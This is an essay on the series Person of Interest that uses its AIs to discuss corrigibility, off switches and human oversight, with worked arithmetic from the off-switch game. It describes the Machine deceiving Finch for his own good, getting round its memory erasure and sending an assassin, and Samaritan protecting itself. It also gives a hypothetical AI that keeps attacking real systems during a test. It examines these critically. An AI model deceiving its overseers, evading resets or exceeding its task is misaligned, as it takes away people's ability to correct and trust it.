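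Finch's rule about numbers would have helped, because it gives people a chance to catch the Machine's mistakes. Durban and his colleagues had to find out for themselves what Reese was doing after they received his number, whereas Granger received a target and had no need to ask whether he deserved to be one.

The Machine apologised once it had recovered, but it could not call Granger off because it had paid her in advance, so Reese had to fight her off himself.

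## Is it wise to release a well-meaning AI?

In ".exe", the episode after "Synecdoche", Finch takes the ICE-9 virus to the National Security Agency's headquarters at Fort Meade. The virus will kill the Machine along with Samaritan. Finch has begun to wonder whether he should have built the Machine, and it responds by simulating a world in which he never did.

That world has some advantages. Ingram and Carter are alive. Samaritan exists, because the government never cared who built its AI, and Greer reports that crime is down and employment is up. But Finch never meets Grace. Reese gets home in time to save Jessica, the woman he loves, but she leaves him anyway and he kills himself. Shaw shoots a man for finding out about the surveillance, and Root works for Greer. LaToya Ferguson, in The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest knows there’s only one answer to “what if?”*, liked that the simulations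 don't push the viewer towards an easy answer.

In the dialogue sunbunny quotes, Finch tells the Machine that the world without it wasn't better or worse, "just…different". The Machine asks, "Are you sure, Harold?" Its point is that Samaritan would have appeared anyway, with nobody to oppose it.

The virus needs a spoken password. Greer works out that only Finch can give it, so he locks the two of them in a room while Samaritan removes the oxygen. Greer dies willingly. Reese and Shaw connect a modem that lets the Machine back into the building, and the Machine flashes the door code to Finch's phone in Morse. It then tells him that it has always known the password and could have imitated his voice, but has left the choice to him. Finch releases the virus.

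The Machine saves Finch when he is about to kill it, and helps him decide to go through with it. This is much better evidence of its character than anything it said on the road, when it was asking for its own freedom. Oshiro sees the Machine's actions as respect for Finch. Samaritan, by contrast, suffocates its most loyal servant to protect itself and then, as Bradley Adams notes in SpoilerTV's *What could have been* (2016), begs Finch to reconsider.

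Finch's choice was less free than it looks, though, because the Machine made the simulations, decided whose lives to show him and saved the most important point for last. Person of Interest Wiki gives the simulations a probability of 96.8 per cent, but Finch had no way to check that figure.

### The wrong roof

The Machine is dying in the finale, "return 0". Samaritan has hidden a copy of itself in a Federal Reserve vault, and when Finch and Reese attack it, a compressed version escapes to a satellite. Only a copy of the Machine can follow it there. Whoever sends that copy from a rooftop antenna will die, because Samaritan will fire a missile at the building.

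Although he has been shot in the stomach, Finch locks Reese in the vault and goes to the roof himself. There the Machine appears to him as Root, and they talk about death until he notices that there is no antenna. The Machine has sent him to the wrong building. Reese is on the right one, and he holds off Samaritan's people until the upload finishes and the missile kills him.

According to TV Insider's *The ‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on the Series Finale’s Farewells* (2016), Reese had made a deal with the Machine to protect Finch no matter what. So after letting Finch make the most important decision of his life in one episode, the Machine tricks him out of another decision in the next. This is reasonably defensible, since Reese had made a choice too and only one of them needed to die. But an AI that deceives someone for their own good is hard to supervise, even if it is kind.

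The copy destroys Samaritan. Nolan, quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *Return 0*, says it could do so because Finch and Root had trained the Machine relentlessly to win in its most pared-down form. A week later the copy returns to Earth, plays a recording the original left to tell it who it was, and rings a payphone for Shaw. Finch has gone to Italy to find Grace. Nobody seems to be in charge of the new Machine, and the characters don't discuss whether its system should be open or closed.

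The ending shows that the Machine cares about people and will die for them. It leaves open whether Finch needed his rules, because the Machine that behaves so well spent years under them. The victory also doesn't prove much about what would happen outside a story. Uproxx's reviewer thought much of ".exe" felt rushed or too easy, given how powerful Samaritan was.

### What the writers meant

Nolan and his fellow executive producer Greg Plageman had been explaining the two AIs for years by then. Plageman said in Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet* that nobody knows whether a real AI would have a sense of morality, so they created one that did and one that might not. He thought the Machine might be capable of some of Samaritan's more drastic acts, such as crashing the stock market, but might decide against them.

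Nolan told Adam Bryant in *Postmortem*, an interview about the fourth-season finale, that Samaritan had set out to make the world a better place but lacked the "careful, cautious training, grounding, ethos" that Finch gave the Machine. If he is right, Samaritan is also a well-meaning AI, at least by its own standards, and good intentions are not enough to tell a safe AI from a dangerous one.

As the last season began, Plageman described Finch's "limiter" in The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world*. Finch had never been comfortable with the idea that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. Root wanted him to stop restraining the Machine because they were losing to Samaritan, "a much more diabolical creation". Her argument loses most of its force once Samaritan is dead.

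In Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, from the third season, Nolan compared the Machine to the CIA, which in 1959 had one group planning to assassinate Fidel Castro and another courting him. The Machine could likewise have a different relationship with each person. That might explain how it can run a team in Washington while telling Finch that it only watches. It would also mean that Finch can't learn what the whole Machine is doing from the part that talks to him.

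The producers also discussed AI with Steve Omohundro, a scientist known for his work on "AI drives". He argues that a capable system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Aurora Snow's review of the third-season discs describes their conversation, which is in a feature called "The Future of A.I." Omohundro (2014), in *Person of Interest DVD*, wrote that the show "beautifully explores" ethical issues of privacy, security and AI. The Machine fits his theory fairly well for most of the series, since it sets up companies, preserves its memories and moves itself to safety. But in ".exe" it acts against its own survival by helping Finch destroy it.

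Peter Watts, a Canadian science-fiction novelist, gave up on the series after a month and came back years later. Watts (2015) still complained about the clichés and clumsy exposition, but called it perhaps the most "consistently well-thought-out and rewarding exploration of artificial intelligence" he had seen. The Machine's early voice, a string of code words cut from different speakers, won him over. He was relieved that it didn't sound like the usual fictional computer that becomes conscious and starts wondering about love. He wrote this a year before "Synecdoche", in which the Machine uses a dead woman's voice and talks about love, and he might have liked this version less. The human voice makes the Machine easier to trust, but it doesn't give Finch any better reason to trust it.

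Nolan has remained uneasy about real AI. In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), he describes an AI, spread across networks, that has learned everything about people and "begins to try to change us". That is close to what the Machine asks permission to do in "Synecdoche". In 2025 he told Semafor, in *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI*, that people were living just before the emergence of "another sentient species". He also wasn't sure whether to be alarmed or flattered that some AI researchers were basing ideas about memory on *Westworld*, his later series, in which traces of erased memories lead robots to consciousness.

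### The same speech from a worse machine

A harmful AI that wanted its freedom could give the Machine's speech word for word. If a good AI and a bad one are equally likely to give it, hearing it should not change Finch's mind about which one he has.

Viewers trust the Machine because they have seen far more than the speech. The series shows how it behaves when Finch isn't looking, and many shots are from its point of view, with its predictions on the screen. Finch can judge it only by its record, which is good but includes a hired assassin, and by what it chooses to tell him.

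So he might want an AI that is safe to live with even if he has misjudged it. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) called this property corrigibility in a paper of that name. A corrigible AI lets its makers correct it or shut it down, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs its safety measures if they break, or at least tells someone, and makes sure people can still correct any systems it builds.

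The Machine's record of accepting human control is mixed. It lets Finch shut it down in ".exe", but it deceives him on the roof. It hired typists to get around the nightly erasure of its memory, though it eventually sent Finch the number of their invented boss, which led him to them. Its copy starts work with no sign that anyone can correct it.

Building a corrigible AI is harder than it sounds. An AI that values its ordinary work more than being shut down has a reason to stop people from pressing the off switch, while one that values shutdown more has a reason to get them to press it. Soares and colleagues had no complete solution. They examined ways of balancing the two exactly, but an AI that values both equally has no reason to keep the switch working.

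### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) tried another approach in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their AI wants what its human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human knows what is good and chooses accordingly, the AI learns from a veto that it was about to make a mistake, so it has a reason not to disable the off switch.

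Say the Machine is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the Machine acts alone, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it defers to an overseer who never makes mistakes, the overseer approves the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Real overseers make mistakes, so suppose Finch is wrong with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring to him is then worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e*, or 7 − 13*e*. This is better than acting alone as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so deferring is still better if Finch is wrong four times out of ten.

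The result changes quickly as the Machine becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Machine's confidence | Acting alone | Deferring to a faultless overseer | Deferring wins if the overseer errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

A Machine that is certain it is right expects to gain nothing by asking Finch, and to lose something if he ever makes mistakes. So it will act alone, which is fine if its certainty is justified. But if the true probability that it is right is still 0.7, it will get 1 on average by acting alone, when it could have had up to 7 by asking.

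Finch can't tell these two cases apart, because the Machine would sound equally sure in both. When it sent an assassin after Reese, it believed he was a threat. In the game, an uncertain AI has a good reason to accept an off switch, but Finch most needs the switch when the AI is sure and wrong.

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, asks Claude to accept human correction mainly because training is imperfect. A model could end up with bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and fix that. A model might also be confident that it should resist correction, and it may be right. But people don't have the model's evidence, so Anthropic wants a model they can trust on the evidence they do have. Claude may still object openly or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but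 it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to get its way. By that standard, the Machine could have argued with Finch about the roof, but it should not have sent him to the wrong one.

An AI can also do harm while carrying out a task people gave it. Suppose a company tests whether its AI can break into computers. The testers tell the AI that its targets are simulated, but they have connected it to the internet by mistake. The AI notices signs that the targets are real but carries on and damages a stranger's system.

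This imaginary AI has no wish to escape and hides nothing, so a search for bad motives would not have found the problem. The example is also a reason not to rely on confinement alone, since people build the barrier and can make mistakes.

### When the overseer is wrong

Limits also do harm, and in the series people die because of them. Before Ingram added his back door, the Machine identified ordinary murder victims and then deleted their names. In the arithmetic above, the Machine would get 1 by acting alone. An overseer who approves everything also gets 1, and one who blocks everything does worse, with 0.

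Delay can also do harm. When a virus slowed the Machine down in the second season, it sent some numbers too late and four people died, according to Person of Interest Wiki. If the harm from waiting for Finch exceeds 6 in the example, the Machine should act without him even if he never makes a mistake. This is a serious argument for letting the Machine act alone in emergencies, but a weaker one for projects like ending humanity's cycles of violence, where there is usually time to ask.

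That project raises a different problem, because the off-switch game assumes that the human has a good idea of what an action is worth. Finch can judge whether to stop a murder, but he would struggle to judge thousands of small changes to strangers' lives, especially if the Machine supplied all his information. He would probably be wrong most often about the kind of power the Machine most wants.

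Finch has arguably made one terrible mistake already. In the third season, the Machine sends the team the number of a congressman who can help Samaritan get access to the government's surveillance feeds, and they conclude that they are meant to kill him. Finch refuses, and Samaritan comes online. If the killing would have stopped Samaritan, his refusal led to many deaths, eventually including Root's and Reese's. But Greer might have found another politician. And an AI that can have people killed whenever its predictions favour killing them is frightening to release, even if it is right this time.

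By the end, Finch is not a very reassuring overseer. He threatens a sick child to get the ICE-9 virus, and in ".exe" he kidnaps and drugs an official to get into Fort Meade. An AI that simply obeyed him would have made him more dangerous. Even the Machine, which had warned him about the virus, helps him steal it.
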